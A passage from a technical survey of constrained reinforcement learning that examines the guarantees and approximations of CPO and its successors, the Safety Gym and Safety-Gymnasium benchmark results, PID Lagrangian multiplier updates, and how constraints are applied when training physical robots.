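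$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar D(\pi,\pi_k)}.$$

The first two terms are the surrogate cost, and the last is the largest possible error. The number $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up costs over many steps. The other arises because one different action can change which states the agent visits for the rest of the episode.

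*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes an earlier bound of this type by Kakade and Langford, which covered only new policies that blend the old action probabilities with those of another policy. The paper extended the bound to all stochastic policies, but its version depended on the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state. Achiam and colleagues replaced the largest divergence with the average, which an algorithm can estimate from the data it has collected.

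### The update with a proof and the one that replaced it

The bound gives a safe update, which maximizes the surrogate reward minus a similar penalty for divergence, over all policies for which the right-hand side is at most $d$. The true cost can't exceed the right-hand side, so it stays within the limit, and the same argument shows that the reward never falls. If the current policy is feasible, the update always has at least one permitted choice, because it can leave the policy unchanged.

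This update would change the policy extremely slowly. With γ = 0.99 and $\epsilon_c$ = 0.1, the coefficient of the square root is about 1,400. If the current policy's cost is 1 below the limit and the surrogate predicts no change in cost, the divergence can be at most about 0.0000005. One update could then raise the probability of an action from 50% to at most about 50.05%.

Achiam and colleagues therefore dropped the error term and used a trust region, a fixed cap δ on the average divergence:

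$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\ & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\ & J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $A$ is the advantage for the reward. With δ = 0.01, the value in their experiments, the same policy could go from 50% to about 57%. But the limit now applies to the surrogate cost instead of to an upper bound on the true cost, so the proof that every policy stays within the limit is lost. A weaker result, their Proposition 2, takes its place:

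$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Achiam and colleagues call this a guarantee of "near-constraint satisfaction", but the permitted excess can be large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$, so if $\epsilon_c$ is 0.1, the policy may exceed the limit by 140. That bound doesn't rule out even an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step, because its total discounted cost is only 100.

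An $\epsilon_c$ of 0.1 is also moderate, since it takes only one state where the new policy is 10 percentage points more likely to choose an action that leads to one extra unit of cost. The trust region does not prevent this, because it caps the average divergence, which a rarely visited state hardly affects.

The experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the factor about 5,600, while a cost of 1 per step adds up to at most 200. The bound therefore excludes nothing unless $\epsilon_c$ is below about 0.036. Keeping the excess below 10, which was the limit in two of the tasks, would require $\epsilon_c$ below 0.002.

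Part of the weakness is in the mathematics rather than the algorithm. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that this bound and its 2015 predecessor become trivial as γ approaches 1. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) gives a replacement that avoids this, and *ACPO* (2023) derives a separate bound for problems with long-run average costs. The original bound allows for one different action altering everything that follows. A robot that soon returns to its normal path after a disturbance would exceed the limit by much less than the bound allows, but a designer cannot use Proposition 2 to show this.

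### What the program computes

Even the trust-region problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of weights. CPO approximates it near the current weights $\theta_k$. It treats reward and cost as linear in the change of weights and the divergence as quadratic:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\theta\ & g^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\\
\text{subject to}\ & (J_c(\pi_k)-d) + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0, \qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.
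\end{aligned}$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of the surrogate reward and cost, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. Proposition 2 assumes an exact solution of the trust-region problem, so its already loose bound does not strictly apply to this approximation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that no theory measures the gap between the approximation and the original problem.

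The approximate problem is convex, so CPO can solve it by finding its multipliers. There is one multiplier for each cost and one for the trust region, however many weights the network has. With a single cost, an explicit formula gives the solution. CPO calculates the multipliers from scratch at every update, so λ can adjust at once when the agent's behaviour changes suddenly.

In the fast/slow problem, this removes the oscillation. Suppose the policy starts at $p = 0.10$ and δ is 0.01. The limit of 0.25 is out of reach at first, so λ is 0 and only the trust region restricts the step. The probability of acting fast rises to 0.14, 0.19 and then 0.247. At the next update the cost limit binds, λ jumps to 0.8, and the policy stops at 0.25. Unlike dual descent, CPO can converge to this mix, because the limit remains a constraint in the problem it solves at each update. The example is favourable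 to CPO, though, because the surrogate cost is exact when there is only one decision, and the calculation assumes that the agent knows the average cost of each action.

In a real task, the program estimates $g$, $b$, $H$ and the current cost from recorded runs. The bounds concern true expectations, so they do not cover sampling errors. The estimates can also be systematically wrong. Achiam and colleagues estimated advantages with neural networks, and for the ant and humanoid robots they had to give later time steps less weight in the cost advantages. Without this change, the program greatly overestimated the slope of the cost and took unsafe steps.

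Computing the step also requires the inverse of $H$, which has a row and a column for every weight in the network. CPO approximates the result with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an initial guess over several rounds. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) identifies three sources of error in CPO, which are sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method, and proposes an algorithm that avoids the last two. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) compared 10 rounds of conjugate gradient with 20 and found that 20 rounds kept the cost within its limit better, but used 10 in its main experiments to save computing time.

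Three further devices limit the damage:

- A backtracking line search shortens the proposed step until the surrogate cost and the divergence are within their limits. This corrects errors from the linear and quadratic approximations. It uses the same recorded data as the proposal, however, so it can't detect a sampling error or a change in the states that the agent will visit.
- A recovery step applies when the policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region appears to meet it. The program then ignores the reward and moves in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The update with the full proof would never need such a step if it started from a feasible policy. Here, the program also gives up the guarantee about reward while it recovers.
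- Cost shaping adds a safety margin. The program trains a small network to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and adds this probability to the cost. The shaped cost is never smaller than the true one, so a policy that keeps it within the limit also keeps the true cost within the limit. The margin depends on the network's predictions, and no theorem shows that it is large enough to offset the other errors.

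Later algorithms use much of the same design. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits a high quantile of the cost instead of its average, but uses the same linear and quadratic approximations, followed by the same kind of line search.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In the circle task, the agent earned reward for running along a wide circle but incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow central strip. There were no walls, so the agent could learn where the strip ended only from the cost. In the gather task, the agent earned a reward of 10 for each apple and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. A simple point mass and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a humanoid did only the circle task.

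| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant, circle | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid, circle | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point, gather | 15 | 0.1 |
| Ant, gather | 500 | 0.2 |

The limit of 0.1 allows the point agent to hit roughly one bomb every ten episodes. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 simulated steps, which made the cost estimates fairly precise, but collecting that many steps on a physical robot would take a long time.

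CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and in the two point tasks it followed the limit almost exactly. By comparison, a primal-dual method with the same trust region and line search usually satisfied the limit by the end but often overshot or overcorrected during training. In the ant circle task, the primal-dual method's cost stayed near the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply, faster than λ could adjust. Starting the point agents with λ = 1,000 kept the cost down but could greatly reduce the reward.

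The fixed-penalty comparison shows how hard it is to choose a weight by hand. In the ant circle task, an agent trained with a weight of 1 maximised reward but incurred very high costs, while one trained with a weight of 5 avoided costs but never learned to earn reward. CPO struck a useful balance between the two without a hand-set weight. The comparison covered only weights of 1, 5 and 50, so a value between 1 and 5 might also have worked, but finding it would have taken more training runs.

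Most of the published curves show the shaped cost, which is what the algorithm limited. In the main comparison, only the point gather task had no shaping, because its episodes were so short. In the other tasks, a curve that settles at the limit therefore implies a true cost somewhat below it. A separate test plotted the true cost with and without shaping. The true cost came close to satisfying the limit without shaping, and shaping generally brought it closer, making up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors.

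These results support the claim that CPO controls average cost better during training than the primal-dual method it was compared with. They do not show that every policy was within the limit, because the curves are averages over five or ten training runs, and a low-cost run can offset a high-cost one. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) noted that the comparison had been qualitative, favouring methods whose curves seemed to have fewer or smaller spikes. He recommended measures that cover everything the agent does in training, such as the average cost over the whole period. By then, his work on a larger benchmark had revealed CPO's weaknesses and led him back to primal-dual methods.

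### Building the limit into the trust region

CPO's trust region can contain unsafe policies, and the cost limit affects an update only when the policy is close enough to the limit for that update to reach it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, redefined the distance between policies so that the trust region contains only safe ones. Their method, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), adds a barrier to the KL divergence. The barrier makes the distance to a policy grow without bound as that policy's cost approaches the limit. An agent that starts with a safe policy and always stays within a finite distance could then never break the limit.

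That argument requires the true cost of each candidate policy, which is exactly what CPO couldn't know either. C-TRPO also uses the surrogate cost in its place. If the current policy is below the limit by a margin $m$ and the surrogate predicts that the cost will rise by $a$, the version in their experiments adds

$$\beta\Big[(m-a)\ln\frac{m-a}{m} + a\Big]$$

to the divergence, where β sets the strength of the barrier. A predicted cost above the limit counts as infinitely far away.

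The extra term restricts increases in predicted cost more tightly as the policy nears the limit. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one update can raise the predicted cost by at most 0.14 when the margin is 1, and by about 0.025 when the margin is 0.04. This practical barrier is weaker than the theoretical one, because the added distance at the limit is only $\beta m$. With these settings, once the margin is below 0.01, the barrier alone cannot stop the policy from using the whole margin in a single update.

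The worst-case bound for C-TRPO has the same form as Proposition 2, but with a smaller effective δ because the barrier uses up part of the permitted distance. The excess falls only with the square root of δ, so reducing it from 140 to 1 in the earlier example would require an effective δ almost 20,000 times smaller.

Milosevic and colleagues also proved that an idealised version stays safe throughout training and converges to the best safe policy. The proof treats training as continuous change instead of separate updates. It also assumes exact gradients, and the researchers did not analyse training with a finite number of samples. The policy must start within the limit, and the network must be able to represent every possible policy. A table of action probabilities can represent them all, but a network of ordinary size for a robot generally cannot.

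In practice the policy can still leave the safe set, so C-TRPO also has a recovery step. Once the policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm only lowers the cost until it reaches 80% of the limit, then resumes increasing reward. This prevents the policy from crossing back and forth over the boundary.

The researchers compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. They added up the excess cost throughout training, without letting periods below the limit offset periods above it. On the combined measure, C-TRPO's final policies were within the limit, while CPO's were not. C-TRPO's reward was close to that of the best methods, and its total excess was clearly smaller than that of the other high-reward algorithms, though not zero. A more cautious method had a smaller excess but earned less reward. Tests with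 parts of C-TRPO removed showed that both the barrier and the stricter recovery rule reduced violations.

### Solving for the actions first and training the network afterwards

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took aim at a different weakness, the linear and quadratic approximations. Their method, CVPO, splits each update into two steps. The first ignores the network and calculates target probabilities for the actions in each state:

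$$q(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big).$$

Here $Q$ and $Q_c$ are the expected future reward and cost after an action, and η controls how far the target can move from the current policy. The program finds λ and η by solving a convex problem in these two variables. The target favours actions with high reward and low cost, while meeting the cost limit and the limit on divergence from the current policy. In the second step, the program trains the network to imitate the target by ordinary supervised learning, within a separate trust region.

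The first step avoids CPO's approximations because it does not have to express the target through the network's weights. But the agent acts with the network, and the second step contains no cost limit, so the cost can rise if the network imitates the target badly. Liu and colleagues allow for this with an extra term of $\epsilon_c/(1-\gamma)$ in their worst-case bound. With γ = 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,500 times $\epsilon_c$, compared with 1,400 times for CPO. The guarantee for a single update is therefore slightly weaker than CPO's, which it was meant to improve on.

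CVPO guarantees that a target within the limit will exist after a bad imitation step, provided that the policy was feasible before the step and the network's trust region is smaller than the target's. However badly the step goes, the old policy is still close enough to serve as a target in the next update. For policies with normally distributed actions, the guarantee extends to two bad steps in a row if the network's trust region is very small and less than an eighth of the size of the target's. The guarantee covers only the target probabilities, so the network may remain over the limit until it learns to imitate them.

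The calculation also assumes that $Q$ and $Q_c$ are known, but the program learns them from stored experience. It uses stored states instead of the states the target policy would visit, so the error from the button example can recur. Converting a per-episode limit into a discounted one also assumes that violations are equally likely at every step. For an episode of 100 steps with γ = 0.99, a limit of 10 violations becomes about 6.3. If all the violations came at the end, where each counts for less, the agent could commit almost 16 before reaching the discounted limit.

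Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated tasks with a point robot or a car. CPO failed to keep the cost within the limit in the goal and button tasks, which the researchers attributed to its approximations. CVPO generally stayed within the limit and reached the same reward as the baselines with 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations. Much of its advantage over CPO probably comes from reusing old data, since an agent that needs less new experience has fewer opportunities to cause harm while it learns. To speed up training, the researchers had shortened the episodes and fixed the positions of goals and obstacles, which made the tasks more predictable than the originals.

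## What the safety benchmarks measured

By 2019 researchers had several algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, but they tested them on different tasks and often judged safety by looking at cost curves. OpenAI then released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with a standard way of scoring reward and safety. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) described the suite and reported the first comparison of algorithms on it. CPO, which is designed to enforce the cost limit at every update, exceeded it on almost every task. A simple Lagrangian method nearly met the limit but lost most of the reward.

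### Counting unsafe steps

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat floor, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels that it must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk. Each robot has three tasks: moving to a marked spot (Goal), pressing the highlighted button among several (Button) and pushing a box to a marked spot (Push). After each success a new target appears, until the episode ends at 1,000 steps.

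The robots must avoid five kinds of objects: forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Level 0 of each task has none of these, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Combining three robots, three tasks and the two upper levels gives 18 environments with constraints. The program rearranges the objects at random before every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

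Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues added these costs up over the episode without discounting and set the limit at 25, so a robot can meet the limit while spending an average of 25 steps out of 1,000 in a forbidden circle or in contact with something it should avoid. The suite defines the costs but lets users set the limit, and later researchers sometimes chose much looser limits.

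Ray and colleagues proposed three measures: the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of the training run divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that training episodes met the limit on average. They preferred the cost rate to adding up only the excess over the limit, because every unsafe step carries risk, including those within the limit. They acknowledged that the cost rate doesn't distinguish a run that swings between 0 and 50 unsafe steps per episode from one that stays at 25.

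### The case for a limit

Ray and colleagues wanted to make constraints the standard way of stating safety requirements in reinforcement learning. They preferred constraints to a fixed penalty because a designer cannot work out in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and because even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not ensure safety during training.

A Lagrangian method addresses the first point but only partly addresses the second, because λ normally rises after the agent has exceeded the limit.

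They also argued that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. A limit on cost expresses this directly. An agent trained on a weighted sum of reward and cost keeps giving up reward to reduce cost past that point.

Critics had objected that constraints might only move the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the cost, because an agent that stays within its cost limit is still unsafe if the cost function omits a danger. Ray and colleagues replied that developers could learn costs from human judgements, as they already did with rewards. They also conjectured that costs would transfer between tasks better than rewards. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product gives little guidance on assembling another. Their experiments did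 not test this, because all the costs in Safety Gym are hand-written.

### The reversal

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. Two ignored the cost: TRPO, the trust-region method that CPO extends, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler method that clips the objective to discourage large policy changes. Two others were the same methods with a Lagrange multiplier added, and the fifth was CPO. They trained each algorithm three times per environment, with different random seeds, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo.

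The table gives averages over the 18 environments at the end of training, as fractions of the result for unconstrained PPO. Excess cost is the cost above 25.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

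If unconstrained PPO has 100 unsafe steps per episode on some task, an excess of 0.593 means about 70 unsafe steps and an excess of 0.026 means about 27. The measure counts only cost above the limit, so random variation leaves a small positive number even for a method whose average cost is at the limit. Ray and colleagues concluded that the Lagrangian methods enforced the constraint more or less reliably and that CPO did not, which contradicted the 2017 experiments. Their ranking rule places any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so CPO's higher return does not make up for its violations.

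Results differed greatly between robots. Each cell below gives the return, then the excess cost.

| Robot | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.348 / 0.054 |
| Car | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.373 / 0.004 |
| Doggo | 0.552 / 1.065 | 0.054 / 0.019 | 0.000 / 0.021 |

Every constrained method failed with the Doggo robot. The unconstrained algorithms learned to walk and earned high returns, so the robot was not too difficult to control. The Lagrangian agents kept the cost down but earned almost no return, and a robot that accomplishes so little has few chances to incur cost. CPO earned about half of PPO's return, but its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's, even though PPO ignored the cost.

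### Why CPO fell behind

Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to its approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than those previously used to test it. The Lagrangian methods also rely on approximate updates, but they probably did better because they correct for past errors. A Lagrangian method raises λ while the measured cost is over the limit, so λ keeps growing until it makes up for updates that consistently produce more cost than expected. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update and keeps no record of earlier errors. If every update leaves the cost 5 higher than CPO predicted, the policy can settle 5 above the limit, where CPO aims for a reduction of 5 at each update but the cost stays the same.

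The test was also less favourable to CPO than the original one. Ray and colleagues left out cost shaping, the learned safety margin that had made up for most of CPO's errors in 2017. They also estimated the average cost from less data. A batch of 30,000 steps contains 30 episodes of Point or Car, whereas each update in the 2017 point tasks used more than 750 shorter episodes. They had tuned the settings of each type of algorithm by hand, and warned that the results did not indicate the best that each could achieve. The comparison therefore shows that CPO's update rule does not keep the cost within the limit by itself, but not how well a carefully tuned CPO with a safety margin would have done.

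### λ as a feedback controller

The result made Lagrangian methods the usual baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium with popularising PPO-Lagrangian, which requires only small changes to PPO's code. But the oscillation remained. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treated it as a control engineering problem, in which the learning agent is the system being controlled, λ is the control input, the average cost is the measured output, and the limit is the target.

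The ordinary update adds up all past deviations from the limit, which engineers call integral control. It reacts late. When the cost first goes over the limit, the sum is still small, and when the cost has come back down, the sum is still large. Stooke and colleagues added two terms, to make the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller common in industry:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,(J_c - d) + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\ J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})\big).$$

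$I$ is the running sum of $J_c - d$, kept at or above zero. The designer chooses the three constant gains, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. The proportional term responds to the current excess over the limit and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term responds to a rise in cost since an earlier measurement, $J_c^{\text{prev}}$, even while the cost is below the limit. It is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows a return to safety. The integral term is still necessary because only it can hold λ above zero once the cost is steady at the limit.

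For example, with a limit of 25, a running sum of 100, and gains of 0.01 for the integral term and 0.1 for the other two, a rise in cost from 30 to 35 brings the sum to 110. The sum contributes 1.1, the excess of 10 over the limit contributes 1.0, and the rise of 5 contributes 0.5, so λ is 2.6. If the cost then drops to 20, the three contributions become 1.05, −0.5 and 0, and λ falls to 0.55. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 1.10 to 1.05.

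The fast/slow problem shows why the proportional term stops the circling. Let $e = p - 0.25$ be the excess cost, and suppose that $p$ follows the gradient, so that it changes at the rate $0.8 - \lambda$. With integral control, λ changes at the rate $K_I e$, which gives

$$e'' + K_I\, e = 0.$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction, which swings forever. The proportional term adds $K_P e'$ to the rate at which λ changes, and the equation becomes

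$$e'' + K_P\, e' + K_I\, e = 0.$$

The new term damps the motion until $p$ settles at 0.25 and λ at 0.8, so the last policy has the right mix of actions. Stooke and colleagues derived the same kind of damping for general smooth problems with an equality constraint, but left a more rigorous analysis to later work. They gave no guarantee for neural networks.

The experiments covered four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs for each setting. On all four tasks, adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training, except at the fastest integral gains. A fast integral gain also removed the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes in response to noise, and the return fell. In the level 2 Goal task with Doggo, the proportional term gave combinations of high return and low excess cost that the ordinary method did not reach with any gain. The derivative term prevented overshoot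 and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. Because the cost estimates were noisy, the program had to smooth both new terms and measure the rise in cost over 15 updates instead of one.

Stooke and colleagues described this as a new state of the art for Safety Gym, but their conditions differed from those of the original comparison. They kept the limit of 25 only for the simplest of the four tasks and used limits of 50, 50 and 200 for the others. A limit of 200 allows one step in five to be unsafe. Their network also had a memory, which the original one lacked. Doggo's good results therefore do not show that PID control would have prevented the failure at 25.

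Stooke and colleagues set the gains by hand, and suitable gains depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct λ ten times larger, so the old gains are ten times too small. They corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. In the simplest task, training then went almost identically with the original rewards, rewards a tenth as large and rewards ten times as large.

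Three papers from 2026 address the update rule. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* observes that most feedback methods still act on the raw constraint error or a smoothed version of it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for outside disturbances, and shows that the ordinary and PID updates have the form of special cases. All its tests were in simulation. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues start from the fact that the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so solving exactly for the best λ at a given cost always gives one of the two extremes. Their method replaces the jump between extremes with a gradual response, which takes a short numerical search to compute.

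### Newer suites and newer methods

Safety-Gymnasium, released in 2023, has become the usual benchmark. It keeps navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym and adds locomotion tasks, in which simulated animals and humanoids earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for going too fast. Most researchers still set the cost limit at 25 and train for 10 million steps.

One of the most recent methods is Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, from Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*. It keeps the ordinary λ update but adds a correction to the multiplier whenever the cost is over the limit:

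$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ J_c - d)}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert^2}.$$

This correction resembles PID's proportional term, except that it acts only above the limit and its strength adjusts automatically. The denominator measures how sharply the cost responds to a change in the network's weights. If the cost is 10 over the limit and changes by 5 for each unit of movement in the weights, the policy has to move about 2 units to get back. If the cost changes by 50 per unit, 0.2 is enough, and the same push would carry the policy far past the limit. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the excess that the correction is meant to remove.

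The correction is zero for any policy within the limit, so it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem. Belouadah and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions and with an approximate cost in place of the true one, a simplified version approaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement. That point may not be the best policy within the limit, and the proof does not guarantee that policies stay within the limit during training.

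They compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. CSPO's average final cost was within the limit on all nine. C-TRPO, the method with a safety barrier in its trust region, met the limit on six, and PPO-Lagrangian and PID each met it on five. The navigation tasks were the hardest, as these final costs show:

| Method | CarButton | CarGoal | PointButton | PointGoal |
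|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.4 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 23.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.8 | 26.8 | 24.1 | 22.0 |
| PID Lagrangian | 32.7 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 25.1 |
| CPO | 33.3 | 27.4 | 25.0 | 26.9 |
| C-TRPO | 34.8 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 24.8 |

Several of the misses are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so just counting passes exaggerates the differences between methods. CPO tends to exceed the limit, but usually by a few unsafe steps. A robot can also meet the limit without being able to do the task. On CarButton, CSPO had the highest return of the methods within the limit, but it was 0.70, compared with 27.11 on CarGoal.

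These costs are averaged in a way that makes the policies look somewhat safer than they are. They are interquartile means, which discard the lowest and highest quarters of the results, including the worst violations. They also cover the last 100 of 500 training rounds, so they describe a long series of policies rather than the final one. Averaging over tasks can hide failures too. Milosevic and colleagues reported that C-TRPO's final policies were safe on a combined measure of eight tasks, whereas Belouadah and colleagues found that its cost was well below the limit on most locomotion tasks but above it on three of the four navigation tasks.

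Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) obtained a different ranking on eight tasks in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their own method, FCPO, combines a penalty with a trust region so that an update has a solution even when the current policy is far over the limit. FCPO met the limit on six tasks, CPO on four, and the other three methods, including PID, on three each. No method met it on PointGoal. The final evaluation used ten seeds for the test episodes but only one for training, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

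PID did badly in both comparisons on PointGoal, the task that had been easiest in 2020. Its return was 6.4 in one and 9.4 in the other, while CPO earned about 20 or more in both. Sun and colleagues observed that PID's controller gains could overcorrect and cause new oscillations. Gains tuned for one network and task apparently do not transfer well to others.

The FCPO evaluation also replaced each policy's random choices with its most probable action. This roughly doubled FCPO's reward on one task, from about 47 in training to 96. The evaluation therefore tested a different policy from the one the algorithm had constrained. In the fast/slow problem, the same procedure would turn the optimal policy into "always slow", which is safe. If the limit were 0.6 instead of 0.25, it would produce "always fast", which breaks the limit every time.

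### What the average leaves out

The results from Sun and colleagues also show that a low average cost can hide high-cost episodes. On the PointCircle task, CPO's mean cost was 15, well within the limit, but the standard deviation was 59. Because costs cannot be negative, at least one episode must have had a cost of more than 200. An expected-cost constraint allows such rare, severe episodes. Milosevic and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the formalism itself, which makes it hard to express a requirement on each episode or each state.

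An indicator cost also does not measure severity. Brushing a vase for one step counts the same as driving into a pillar at full speed, and standing in a forbidden circle for ten steps counts ten times as much as either. Because Ray and colleagues put all hazards under a single limit, an agent could reduce one kind of accident and have more of another without its score changing. Some dangers have no cost, such as hitting the vase in the level 1 Goal tasks. Ray and colleagues described their hazards as inspired by practical problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them, so 25 unsafe steps do not correspond to any particular number of injuries or broken objects.

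The final scores understate the harm done during learning. A training run of 10 million steps contains 10,000 episodes. If the average episode is exactly at the limit, the run satisfies the benchmark's constraint throughout, but the agent takes 250,000 unsafe steps before training ends. A 100-million-step run with Doggo would include 2.5 million.

Actual runs also exceed the limit many times. In the CarGoal task, Belouadah and colleagues counted an average of 117 violations per run for CSPO and 141 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO typically needed about four rounds of 20,000 steps to get back within the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian about seven. The paper's measure of how often violations occur leaves out the first 30% of training, when the agent knows least about the hazards.

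Ray and colleagues argued that standard methods must keep having accidents to learn about them, because these methods discard their data after each update and have no model of the world. They recommended methods that store data on past accidents or learn to predict new ones. They also proposed testing whether an agent that has learned to be safe in one task stays safe while learning another. If so, it could do its most dangerous learning before it enters a setting where accidents matter.

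## Constraints on real robots

Most researchers who build walking or driving robots do the dangerous part of training in a simulator, then copy the finished network onto a physical robot without training it further. Four-legged robots, a wheeled robot and humanoids have run constrained policies trained this way. At least one robot arm was trained on physical hardware under a constraint. The constraints mostly limit torque, joint speed and collisions. The constrained training does not prove, in any of these trials, that the physical robot will stay within those limits.

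### Learning on the hardware

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained a seven-joint Sawyer arm to bring a cube to a target on a crowded table. The cube had to be visible to a camera at least 95% of the time, although obstacles or a turn of the wrist could hide it. They used a Lagrangian method in which a network outputs a separate λ for each state. The expected future visibility then has to reach 95% from every state the arm visits, so easy stretches can't offset hard ones. But visibility is still averaged over the future, so with γ = 0.99 and 20 steps per second, the constraint allows the cube to be hidden for the next quarter of a second if it then stays in view.

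An untrained arm does not meet the visibility requirement, which ruled out methods such as CPO that assume a starting policy that already satisfies the constraints. The network's estimate of future visibility reached the required level after about 200 training steps and barely changed from then until about step 2,500, by which time the arm had learned to reach the target. Bohez and colleagues reported these estimates, but not how often the camera lost sight of the cube. Losing sight of it did no damage. A separate cap limited the arm's speed to 7 centimetres per second along each axis throughout.

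A legged robot can break when it falls. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports that only two robots had previously learned to walk in the real world, both with simple rewards. One had six legs, which kept it stable, and the other had a separate policy for getting up after a fall. The paper's method, which also trains a real quadruped, raises the penalties and lowers the weight on the main reward when the robot moves towards unsafe states. The paper notes that constrained methods still cannot guarantee near-zero violations during learning.

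### Training in a simulator

Falls in simulation are harmless, so a robot trained there has little need for the main advantage claimed for CPO, which is keeping every policy within the limit during training. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, say that safe exploration is unimportant when the robot learns in simulation. The final policy's behavior on the real robot matters more.

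Forbidding violations during training can prevent a robot from learning. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) tried cutting off a simulated robot's future reward whenever it broke any constraint. The robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some constraint.

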